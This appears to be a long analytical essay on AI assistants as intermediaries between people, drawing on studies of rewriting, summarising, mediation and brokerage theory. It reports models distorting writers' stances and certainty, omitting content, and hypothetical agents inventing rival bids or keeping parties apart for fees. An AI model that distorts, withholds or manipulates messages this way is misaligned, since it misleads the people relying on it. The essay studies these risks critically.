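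Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. With AI help, the same writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on scales from 0 to 100, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. Readers also thought the writers were richer and better educated. The average change was about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked only from a numerical rating. Nadia therefore risks less distortion of her meaning if she gives her assistant a full draft rather than a few notes.

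Most writers disliked the idea of looking more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect didn't make them edit more. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't work either. Röttger and colleagues had more success generating several versions and using a second model to pick the one likely to be closest to the writer's position. This more than halved the effect, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the chosen versions also seemed less clear and confident. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to leave this bias in place, even if nobody intended it.

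The bias also affected readers' behavior and opinions. In a game with real money, they entrusted AI-assisted writers with about 1.6p more out of 20p, and AI-assisted paragraphs changed their opinions slightly more. This persuasive advantage disappeared when AI had barely changed how the writer came across.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found a shift towards neutrality instead. In the study, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who had the chatbot write much of the text. The two findings may be compatible. The British writers had to state an opinion first, which gave the model a position to strengthen, while a model given only a question may discuss both sides. The Americans also chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who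 used it most may already have had weaker opinions.

An AI asked to correct only the grammar of a text can still change its meaning. In a 2021 essay, a student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When Abdulhai and colleagues told a Claude model to fix the grammar, it wrote that America was not ready because the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*. This looks like a plain error, because the new reason contradicts the conclusion. The model also dropped the word "perhaps", which is part of a pattern.

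In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the type of text, between 24% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report mentioned a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

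Another model judged how certain each sentence sounded. There is some reason to trust its judgments, because they matched the average opinion of a panel of 129 people more closely than a typical panel member's did. People exaggerate too, and a human secretary might have dropped the "may" from Nadia's "may be damp". Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that around 30% of scientific findings sound stronger once the media have reported them.

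### Sorting and translating it

If Tomasz's assistant puts the email below thirty others, he may never open it. The order can also affect how he responds to what he does read. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results pages. Those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes towards its position on the issue, and the shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Placement made no detectable difference to what they intended to do or which policies they supported. This suggests that whoever decides what comes first in an inbox has some influence even over a reader who scrolls to the bottom, though an inbox isn't a page of search results.

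Translation can also distort messages. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) sent texts through chains of translations and compared each new English version with the original. The amount of distortion depended on how similar the other languages were to English and how common they were in the models' training data. It often grew when the chain included more languages or more models. The study measured how much meaning and factual accuracy the texts lost, but didn't test whether the losses favoured anyone. Translating a message once from English into Polish is an easier task, so the findings would matter more if Nadia and Tomasz exchanged messages for weeks and their assistants kept translating and quoting earlier ones.

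### Summarising it

Tomasz gets forty emails a day and reads a two-line summary of each. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the conclusions had become broader. For example, "patients in the trial improved" might become "patients improve" or "doctors should use this treatment".

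Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Their definition is strict, since a change from past to present tense is enough to count. But the conclusions in experts' summaries of full medical articles were not significantly broader than the originals, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Claude models showed no significant tendency to broaden conclusions, so machine summaries don't inevitably do this. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier.

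Summaries can also change the tone of a text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the four models tested changed the framing of about 15% of interviews and product reviews, for instance from neutral to positive, and one changed 34.5%. What the models included also depended partly on where it appeared in the text, so whether a summary mentions Nadia's worry about payment might depend on whether she puts it in her first line or her last.

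In a nine-country survey, 20% of people had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). The largest check on how assistants treat news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For this study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

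The most common problem, in 31% of answers, was sourcing. Some answers cited pages that didn't support them, and others gave no source. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by quoting a Radio France comedy segment as though it were reporting. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers. The journalists may have judged the answers more harshly because their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences, but anyone can check whether a link supports a claim. The assistants were also improving. Among the answers BBC journalists reviewed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37%.

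In July 2026 the EBU was still citing these results from the previous year, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026). A test that August was more encouraging. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on foreign propaganda and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

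An intermediary that corrects a falsehood is no longer passing on the message faithfully. If Nadia wrongly believes that her contract allows two weeks' delay, a faithful messenger tells Tomasz what she believes. If an assistant quietly corrects her mistake in the message, Tomasz learns what the contract allows but not that Nadia misunderstands it.

### Drafting the answer

Tomasz's assistant drafts a reply that offers to start the floor on Monday if Nadia pays first. If he sends it, the assistant has influenced what he asks for and perhaps what he wants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. This assistant affected the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey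 afterwards.

Naaman and his colleagues later extended this to other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. The abstract, in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, reports that people's attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* adds that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text. For example, someone who ignored a suggestion opposing the death penalty might still end up slightly more opposed to it. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

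The researchers chose the direction of the bias, as an operator with an agenda would. Their results show that selective distortion would work if a company tried it, and that users' vigilance would be a poor defence, but they aren't evidence that any company has tried it.

### Leaving things out

An assistant can also fail to pass on information, either by refusing to answer or by leaving something out. Refusals are rare, at least for news. The four assistants in the EBU and BBC test declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Refusals are also easy to notice, but an omission from a fluent summary is not. Suppose the summary Tomasz reads covers the delay and the floor but leaves out the 14th. He then asks for the money on Monday, and Nadia thinks he has ignored her, but neither has any reason to blame the assistant.

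Some designers build in an omission on purpose. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an assistant for groups in which a junior member may be afraid to disagree. The assistant paraphrases the junior member's objection and posts it as its own. In one version, it also mixes in objections it has made up. The others can't tell which objections came from a colleague. The designers chose this omission to protect the junior member, so it is a selective distortion, though a well-meant one.

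### A model at each end

Most experiments test one alteration at a time, but Nadia's email goes through two assistants. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the same model writes and reads a message. They had the model write an argument taking one of five assigned positions on a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax". In a separate session, the model received the argument and the proposition and had to identify the writer's position. They ran 100 trials for each of 112 propositions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

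| Original position | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 80.0% | 67.5% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 16.8% | 64.2% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 90.3% | 51.5% |
| Average | 59.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |

The table gives the share of messages whose position the model preserved. GPT-5.4 nearly always preserved strong opinions but seldom preserved mild ones, mainly because it turned them into strong ones. None of the nine models tested averaged more than 70% with ordinary instructions. GPT-5.4 reached 77.5% when Liu and colleagues told it to check its work against the original position and let it reason for longer.

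This test is harder than a normal email exchange in one respect. The model that writes the argument receives only a label, and someone who agrees may give much the same reasons as someone who agrees strongly. An assistant that had Nadia's own sentences would have more evidence of her view. When people did the reading for one proposition, the results suggested that both the writing and the reading contributed to the drift.

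A message can become more distorted each time an assistant rewrites it. In the study of certainty, one Claude model made 20% of medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. But in scientific text, most of the change came with the first rewrite. Passing a message through several assistants that summarise it is therefore riskier in some subjects than in others.

### Does anyone benefit from the changes?

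When researchers let the models behave as usual, they mostly found steady bias, with some plain errors. GPT-5.4, for example, exaggerated mild agreement about as often as mild disagreement, so it would not consistently help one side of an argument. GPT-4.1 preserved mild agreement about 60% of the time but mild disagreement only 17%, which would hurt anyone who objected politely, whether or not they were paying for the assistant. The hiring models that preferred machine-written summaries had the same sort of steady bias.

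One result in *Stance Drift* looks more suspicious. GPT-5.4 sometimes turned agreement into disagreement when the proposition was that people should abandon AI, a change that an AI company might welcome. One proposition out of 112 isn't enough to show that this was deliberate. A better test would compare it with proposals to abandon other technologies, such as nuclear power or private cars, to see whether the model reversed agreement more often for AI.

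Selective distortion appeared only where researchers had built it in, but developers clearly could build it in too. Röttger and colleagues picked the paragraph likely to be closest to the writer's own position, and a developer could use the same method to pick the one that best suited the company. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because, as *Playing with the dials of belief* points out, people outside the major AI companies know little about how those companies set their assistants' behaviour or how often they change it. The lack of evidence for selective distortion is therefore only weakly reassuring.

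A steady bias can also become selective distortion without any change to the software. *Playing with the dials of belief* imagines a company that makes its assistant more soothing in political conversations. The change might tone down anger about policing more than anger about taxes, because of how the training data labelled each kind of complaint. This is a bias as long as nobody at the company knows about it, but if an executive finds out and keeps the setting because it pleases a government customer, the company is using it to control what people tell each other.

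### What the intermediary learns from both sides

While working on her email, Nadia told her assistant that she could live with a delay of three weeks. Tomasz told his that another job had fallen through and his crew was free on Monday. Anyone who knew both facts would have a better idea than either of them of what the two might agree to. This information advantage doesn't depend on changing any wording.

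Information from both sides comes together only if some company can see both conversations. That might be an operator whose assistant Nadia and Tomasz both use, or a developer that receives messages from two different operators. Using the same model at both ends isn't enough, because two assistants can run on the same model and share nothing except the emails. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, the session that read the argument had no access to the one that wrote it.

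How the company can use the information depends on which copies are kept. An assistant can use today's conversation next month only if its memory is switched on, and then normally only for the same user. Switching memory off doesn't necessarily delete the operator's records, so the operator's staff may still be able to look up conversations the assistant can't recall. If a contract requires the developer to delete each message as soon as the model has answered, the developer has nothing to search later, but its systems still process the message and could act on it at the time.

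Letting a developer train models on the messages is a slower and vaguer way to pass on information. A model trained on thousands of builders' emails may get better at guessing what a builder will accept, but it is unlikely to reproduce the fact that Tomasz is free on Monday, and the developer will release it long after that Monday. Much of a broker's information advantage comes from hearing things early, so stored conversations that staff or software can search today are probably worth more for this purpose than training data.

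Rules that protect personal data may still let a company learn from averages. With enough conversations, an operator could work out how long a delay café owners usually tolerate without knowing who Nadia is. Röttger and colleagues estimate that there are tens of billions of requests for AI writing help a month, so the largest companies have a lot of data to average.

People may also agree to share information before they understand what sharing it will be like. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) followed an older adult and a relative for three months while an AI system turned sensor data into written summaries of the older person's day. The older participant had raised no concerns about sharing when shown samples. Over the three months, they came to see that the summaries were really for the relative, and mistakes that had been fun to catch became annoying, though the study covered only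 this one pair. The system also had access to far more detail about the older person's day than the relative ever read.

Nadia and Tomasz can still meet in the café, look at the floor together and settle the date, so an operator that has read everything may have no control over their deal. But it could use the information elsewhere, for instance by offering Tomasz's free Monday to another customer before he tells anyone else about it.

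## Do AI intermediaries bring parties together or keep them apart?

If a company knows that Nadia can wait three weeks and that Tomasz is free on Monday, it could suggest that they talk, and they would probably settle the date in five minutes. Or it could keep this to itself and go on passing offers between them, charging for each one, as Simmel's *tertius gaudens* would. A broker who introduces people or helps them work together is a *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins".

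### Profiting from a rivalry

Simmel described two main forms of *tertius gaudens*, and the third party can set its own terms in both. In the first, two parties become rivals because they want the same third party's favour. For example, two builders who have never met may both want to refit Nadia's kitchen, and their rivalry ends once she picks one of them. In the second, the two parties are already enemies and each wants the third as an ally. When two hostile states both court a neighbour, the neighbour's choice of side may start a war.

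The buying public was Simmel's broadest example. Sellers who compete freely try to anticipate what buyers want. But buyers as a group still depend on sellers, so an agreement among the sellers would immediately shift the advantage to them. An AI agent that collects quotes from several builders for Nadia lets her benefit from their competition as the buying public does, without doing anything underhand.

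Rivals can also lose when a third party plays them off against each other. In Simmel's day, English carpenters and shipbuilders fought over which trade had the right to do a job, and employers could threaten to give either trade's work to the other. One proposed solution was to fix a wage for each kind of work, whichever trade did it. Employers could still choose between the trades, but could no longer use that choice to push wages down. Fixed prices would similarly protect builders from an AI agent that played them off against each other.

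A divider goes further and provokes the quarrel. According to Simmel, the Incas split each conquered people in half and gave the two chiefs slightly different ranks. The small difference kept both men jealous, whereas equals might have shared the leadership and a clear inferior might have accepted his place. Simmel thought dividers did best when neither side could see what they were doing. They have reason to hide it, because research by Halevy, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), found that people see dividers as dominant but untrustworthy.

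Brokers can also introduce people for their own gain. For this reason, Kwon and colleagues agree with Burt that *tertius separans*, "the third who separates", is a better name for a broker who keeps people apart. They also cite research suggesting that separating works better in competitive markets where few people know each other, and joining works better where people already cooperate. The same broker may do both, depending on the task.

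### The third who joins

The management researcher David Obstfeld introduced the idea of *tertius iungens* in a 2005 article. AcaWiki's *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation* summarises the four strategies he describes for a broker: coordinate two parties who are unlikely ever to meet, actively keep them apart and exploit the gap, introduce them and step back, or introduce them and stay on as a coordinator.

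Obstfeld studied a division of a Detroit carmaker that was designing a new car. He surveyed its 440 professional staff, and 152 replied. Some questions measured their joining orientation, meaning how inclined they were to introduce people who didn't know each other or to help those who did work together. Others asked about their contacts, which showed how many structural holes each person's network had. He also identified 73 innovations from the design process and asked people how much, if at all, they had been involved in them.

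People with a stronger joining orientation were more involved in innovation, and so were people with *fewer* structural holes. The second result can be reconciled with Burt's apparently opposite finding in the electronics company, because the two studies measured different things. Burt's judges rated ideas, which the managers he studied did little to carry out, while Obstfeld asked about innovations that people had worked on.

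Carnabuci and Diószegi (2015), in *Social Networks, Cognitive Style, and Innovative Performance*, quote Obstfeld's explanation that the people around structural holes are "inherently more difficult to mobilize or coordinate". For example, an engineer might hear from a salesman that drivers keep spilling coffee and think of a better cup holder. To get it into the car, she needs designers, buyers and a factory manager to agree, which is easier if they already know each other.

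Obstfeld's results don't prove that introducing people causes innovation. About two-thirds of the staff didn't reply. Those who did reported both their own inclination to introduce people and their own involvement in innovation, so someone with a high opinion of themselves might have scored well on both. Working on an innovation also gives people more reasons to introduce colleagues.

Later research supports parts of Obstfeld's account. *Empowerment Mitigates Gender Differences in Tertius Iungens Brokering* (2022) found that his scale largely agreed with another measure of joining, and that both were distinct from measures of mediating and separating, so liking to introduce people is different from liking to be in the middle. *Connecting others*, a study of 924 biomedical scientists, found that the relationship between gaps in scientists' networks and their involvement in medical innovation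 depended on how inclined they were to bring others together.

In a study of all the employees of a design and manufacturing firm, Carnabuci and Diószegi found that the effect of structural holes also depends on how a person thinks. Structural holes helped people who preferred to improve existing methods, perhaps because they needed a supply of unfamiliar ideas. People who naturally came up with unusual ideas did better in close-knit networks, where they could more easily find support.

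An AI intermediary could carry the engineer's idea to every department in seconds. This would help people find new ideas, which structural holes already favour, but it would help less with carrying them out unless the system also got the designers and the factory manager to work together.

### Agreement without contact

Much of the work on AI mediators starts from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how communication leads to mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works.

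Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that person wrote. The system then combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election. Members rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set. The process takes about 15 minutes.

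The 5,734 participants in the 2024 study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. This lead is modest, but the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took minutes. Groups also disagreed less after a mediated discussion, but not after an unmediated one.

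Tessler and colleagues report that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, and that its revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than that. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, so the machine's designers can change whose views count for more by changing how it adds up the votes.

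Neither that choice nor the goal of agreement is neutral. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation. Habermas did not think that discussion should be steered towards agreement. A statement that everyone can accept may also avoid the point they most need to argue about.

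The Habermas Machine is an unusual joiner because it brings members' opinions closer together even though they write to the machine and not to each other. They may finish with more in common and still have no tie. In Obstfeld's terms, this is closer to coordinating parties who will never meet than to introducing them. By contrast, Simmel described a kind of mediator who "seeks to eliminate himself" so that the two sides can deal directly.

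*Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives would let busy people take part, but would also give them even less reason to meet.

### Mediating a live dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediators while the two sides were still arguing. In the experiment, 164 people played an online seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller said the buyer had misread the listing, and they had posted bad reviews of each other. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator with no training in mediation, or no mediator.

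Before the argument, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the two reviews and an apology. The mediators could see both sides' points, which gave them an information advantage. If the buyer cared most about the refund and the seller cared most about the bad review, a mediator could suggest swapping one for the other.

The AI mediator suggested a trade of this sort at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It also calmed the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators had no significant effect. (Another model rated the emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's.)

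It is less clear whether this helped the two sides reach a deal. They walked away from 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with none and 58% with a human, but differences this large could easily be due to chance. When the two sides had different priorities, AI mediation seemed to produce better deals for them overall than human mediation, but this result was also borderline. Because the buyer was always a machine, the study can't show how two angry people would respond.

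An AI system can also prepare people for a meeting and leave the mediation to a human. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares each party separately and writes a report for the mediator. The parties still talk to each other directly, but the paper's two studies had only 38 and 22 participants and didn't test the meeting itself.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had less success with groups whose members talked directly to each other. They asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations among charities after a five-minute online chat. Groups with an AI facilitator did not agree significantly more than groups without one. The Habermas Machine may have done better because its designers trained it to write statements that people would endorse, whereas these facilitators were general-purpose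 models that had only been given instructions.

The facilitators did shift the share of money going to certain charities, by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more under the same conditions. Parisi and colleagues looked for these shifts in an exploratory analysis, so some may be chance. Nothing suggests that the shifts served anyone's interests, so they look more like a steady bias than a control advantage. But they show that people can like a facilitator without noticing that it has influenced the result.

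### Changing who meets whom

Other experiments looked at whether AI could change people's ties. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, 711 people discussed controversial subjects in small chat rooms and could move between rooms. Some received AI message suggestions based on their own views, while others received suggestions that also reflected the views of others in the room.

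Suggestions based only on the user's views did little to change how much people sorted themselves by opinion. Suggestions that considered other people's views reduced this sorting, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions. Telling people to write in the same considerate way, without AI help, had no detectable effect on who talked to whom. Many writing assistants are built around a single user, so they probably don't bring people together in this way, even if they don't drive anyone apart.

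McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, gave an AI system a more direct role. It acted as a controller of ties, advising people which ones to make or break, and carried no messages. Groups of 16 played a game for real money. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 0.05 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.1, or defect and pay nothing. A cooperator with four neighbours therefore paid 0.2 and created benefits worth 0.4. Defectors still received whatever their neighbours gave.

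After each round, the AI planner recommended changes to the network, which players could accept or refuse. It had learned by trial and error with simulated players. On average, 69.5% of players in a group cooperated at the start. By round 15, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose ties never changed, 57.0% in groups that received random recommendations, and 61.2% in groups where a simpler program separated defectors from cooperators. In groups with the AI planner, it had risen to 77.7%.

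The planner nearly always recommended ties between cooperators and recommended breaking every tie between two defectors. Early in the game it also introduced many defectors to cooperators, which seems to have encouraged the defectors to change. Later it became more protective of the cooperators. A simple set of rules based on this strategy worked about as well, so the planner's success didn't depend on anything in the neural network that the rules left out.

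When McKee and colleagues tested a planner that tried to connect as many people as possible, cooperation fell steeply. One reason may be that a cooperator connected to all 15 other players had to pay 0.75 units a round, whether or not those players gave anything back. A good intermediary therefore has to be selective about whom it connects, and sometimes has to separate people for the group's benefit.

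### What the intermediary is paid for

None of these AI systems gained directly from keeping people apart, so the experiments can't show how an AI agent with that incentive would behave. A direct test would put an agent between a seller and two buyers and tell it to earn as much as possible for its operator. Researchers could then count how often it withheld a buyer's contact details or invented a rival bid, and compare the counts under different fee arrangements.

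A small example shows why it could matter how an AI intermediary charges. Suppose Nadia's café orders bread from a baker, Ines, through an AI intermediary. The café places four orders a month for a year, 48 in all, each worth £40 to the two of them together before fees. If they dealt directly, Ines could ask what sells and change what she bakes, so each order would be worth £50. The intermediary's operator could introduce them after the first month, but they would then place the other 44 orders without it.

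If the operator charges £5 an order, it earns £240 by remaining the intermediary all year but only £20 if it introduces the parties to each other. A fee for each message would have much the same effect.

Suppose instead that the intermediary takes 10% of what the two parties gain over the year, including any gain from direct orders. If it stays in the middle, they gain 48 × £40 = £1,920 and it earns £192. If it introduces them, they gain 4 × £40 + 44 × £50 = £2,360 and it earns £236. It therefore earns £44 more by introducing them, even though they then no longer need it.

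| How the operator charges | It stays in the middle | It introduces them after a month |
|---|---|---|
| £5 an order | £240 | £20 |
| 10% of the gain | £192 | £236 |
| 10% of the gain, but they report only half of it after the introduction | £192 | £126 |
| 10% of the gain, but direct orders are worth only £30 | £192 | £148 |

The third row shows the main weakness of charging for the outcome. Once Nadia and Ines deal directly, the operator can't easily see how much they gain, and they have a reason to understate it. In this example, the operator is worse off for introducing them if they report less than 80% of their later gains.

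In the last row, direct dealing works worse, perhaps because Nadia and Ines don't share a language. All three then do better if the operator stays between them. Charging for the outcome rewards the operator for choosing whichever arrangement is more useful to its customers, even when that isn't an introduction.

The operator could also sell the introduction. It would lose £220 in order fees, while Nadia and Ines would save that £220 and gain another £440 from better orders, so any price between £220 and £660 would leave everyone better off. But Nadia can't tell what an introduction to Ines is worth until they have met, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it.

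Paying mediators for good deals isn't enough to make them mediate well. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 for an agreement, with more for deals that made better use of the two sides' different priorities, and no bonus if either side walked away. The mediators still rarely suggested trades, even though trades could have raised their bonus.

The operator of an AI intermediary receives the fee, and the fee affects the system's behaviour only if someone builds it into the instructions or the training. McKee and colleagues rewarded their planner partly for how much money the group accumulated, and it learned to connect people in ways that helped them cooperate. If a company used the same method but rewarded the number of paid messages, the system might learn to discourage people from dealing directly with each other, even if nobody had asked it to.

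## Can AI mediation open gaps that were not there before?

In Burt's theory, brokers find a structural hole and span it. An AI assistant that joins a group where everyone already talks to each other may open a hole if colleagues begin to ask it questions they used to ask each other. This can happen without anyone discouraging contact between them, simply because asking the assistant is quicker.

### Five colleagues and an assistant

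Suppose five people run a hospital's finance office, and each regularly talks to the other four, which makes ten direct ties. The hospital then adds an assistant that can read the office's files and messages. When Maya wanted to know why an invoice was late, she used to ask Dev, who deals with the supplier. Now she asks the assistant, which finds the reason in Dev's notes. She gets her answer in seconds and doesn't interrupt him. But Dev doesn't learn that the delay is causing her trouble, and she doesn't hear that he is thinking of dropping the supplier. After a year of this, they may have lost the habit of talking.

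Burt's constraint index can be used to measure this change. At first the assistant has five contacts who all know one another, and no pair depends on it. If all ties are equally strong, its constraint is 5 × (0.2 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.2)², or about 0.65. If all ten direct ties between colleagues lapse, the indirect shares disappear and its constraint falls to 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. Each colleague's constraint rises from 0.65 to 1.00, because the assistant is now their only contact. All ten pairs now depend on the assistant, which makes it an essential intermediary.

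Critics of the index object that it mostly reflects how many contacts a party has. The assistant has five throughout, so its own change comes entirely from the lapse of other people's ties. (The colleagues' scores do partly reflect size, since each of them goes from five contacts to one.)

What matters in between is which ties lapse, as well as how many:

| Direct ties left among the colleagues | Assistant's constraint | Assistant's betweenness | Pairs that depend on it |
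|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Five, forming a ring | 0.56 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Six, with one colleague left out | 0.53 | 4 | 4 |
| None | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |

If everyone still talks to two others in a ring, news can reach the whole office without the assistant. But someone with no direct ties, perhaps a new recruit who works from home, depends on the assistant to reach all four of the others. The assistant's constraint is almost the same in both cases, so measuring it would do little to help the hospital notice that person's dependence.

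The example counts the assistant as a member of the network. The sociologist Canhui Liu argues for this in *How AI is reshaping social structures* (2025), an article for the Institute for the Future of Work, on the grounds that AI agents now schedule meetings and answer emails for people. But the assistant is a broker only because it passes what Dev knows to Maya. If the two of them stopped talking because of a general chatbot that knows nothing about Dev's work, the gap between them would have no broker.

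### An experiment in which ties multiplied

In the one randomised experiment that measured networks directly, people with an AI assistant ended up with more ties. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some received an assistant customised with the firm's knowledge, and the rest worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had become more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks.

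*Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, published in HCL Review, reports that employees with the assistant gained about 7.8 collaboration contacts on average, compared with 1.1 for the others, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing contacts, compared with 0.8. They approached more people and were approached by more. The assistant could look up customer histories, product specifications and past communications, so a salesman could use it to find out which technician had solved a similar problem and learn enough to ask her a sensible question.

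Technical support staff, whom the researchers call specialists, gained more knowledge-sharing ties than sales staff, whom they call generalists. The generalists gained more in output, taking on about 3.6 extra projects each. HCL Review suggests that the assistant could do some of the generalists' routine knowledge sharing but couldn't replace the specialists' expertise. If so, the assistant may have taken over some human brokerage even as the network around it grew denser.

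It is unclear how Büchsenschuss and colleagues assigned the assistant. They first wrote that they randomised the 42 teams, but in the revised abstract of *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* they wrote that they randomised the members of those teams. If they randomised whole teams, there are only 42 independent units, so chance could have affected the result more. If they randomised members, a new tie between someone with the assistant and someone without it counts for both groups, so the measured effect would be too small. A difference as large as 7.8 to 1.1 is probably real in either case.

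The study's three-month length is a bigger limitation, because habits like Maya's take longer to fade. The firm's leaders had also endorsed the assistant and trained people to use it, and a new tool gives colleagues something to talk about. The ties seem to come from surveys, so employees who had heard that the assistant would help them collaborate may have been more likely to recall contacts.

The two abstracts also explain the effect differently. The first suggests that the assistant acted as a translator, making it easier for people with different expertise to work together. The second replaces this with the idea that the assistant freed up time for collaboration. If free time was the main cause, the new ties might not last, since managers can fill that time with more projects.

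### Fewer questions for colleagues

Other research suggests that people who use AI have less reason to approach each other. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 American office workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI, and to rate how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when they imagined using AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41), followed by checking a piece of work (0.26). For looking up facts and seeking reassurance, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

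Ratings were 0.31 points lower when people used the AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the conversation. Each arrangement made up about half of the AI scenarios, so private use must have lowered the ratings by roughly 0.39 points and shared use by about 0.09. Participants explained that a colleague who can see the conversation doesn't need the whole background and knows that the user has already tried. The ratings measure intentions, though, and people may behave differently when a deadline is close.

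Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers about how their work had changed. They commonly reported going to Claude first with questions they would once have asked colleagues. One person reported asking far more questions than before and sending 80–90% of them to Claude. This does not necessarily mean that colleagues get fewer questions, since someone who asks five times as many questions as before and sends 80% to an AI system still asks colleagues the same number. About half of those interviewed said their team's way of collaborating was unchanged, but others had less contact with colleagues, and one senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions. This shift has probably gone further among employees of an AI company than among most office workers.

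A tie can also lapse because the person being asked would rather not answer. Hou, Muthusekaran and Man (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students, who described sending classmates' questions to AI instead of helping. Some felt isolated as a result. One Anthropic employee disliked that "have you asked Claude?" had become the usual reply. Maya may still want to ask Dev, but she will probably stop if he keeps telling her to ask the assistant.

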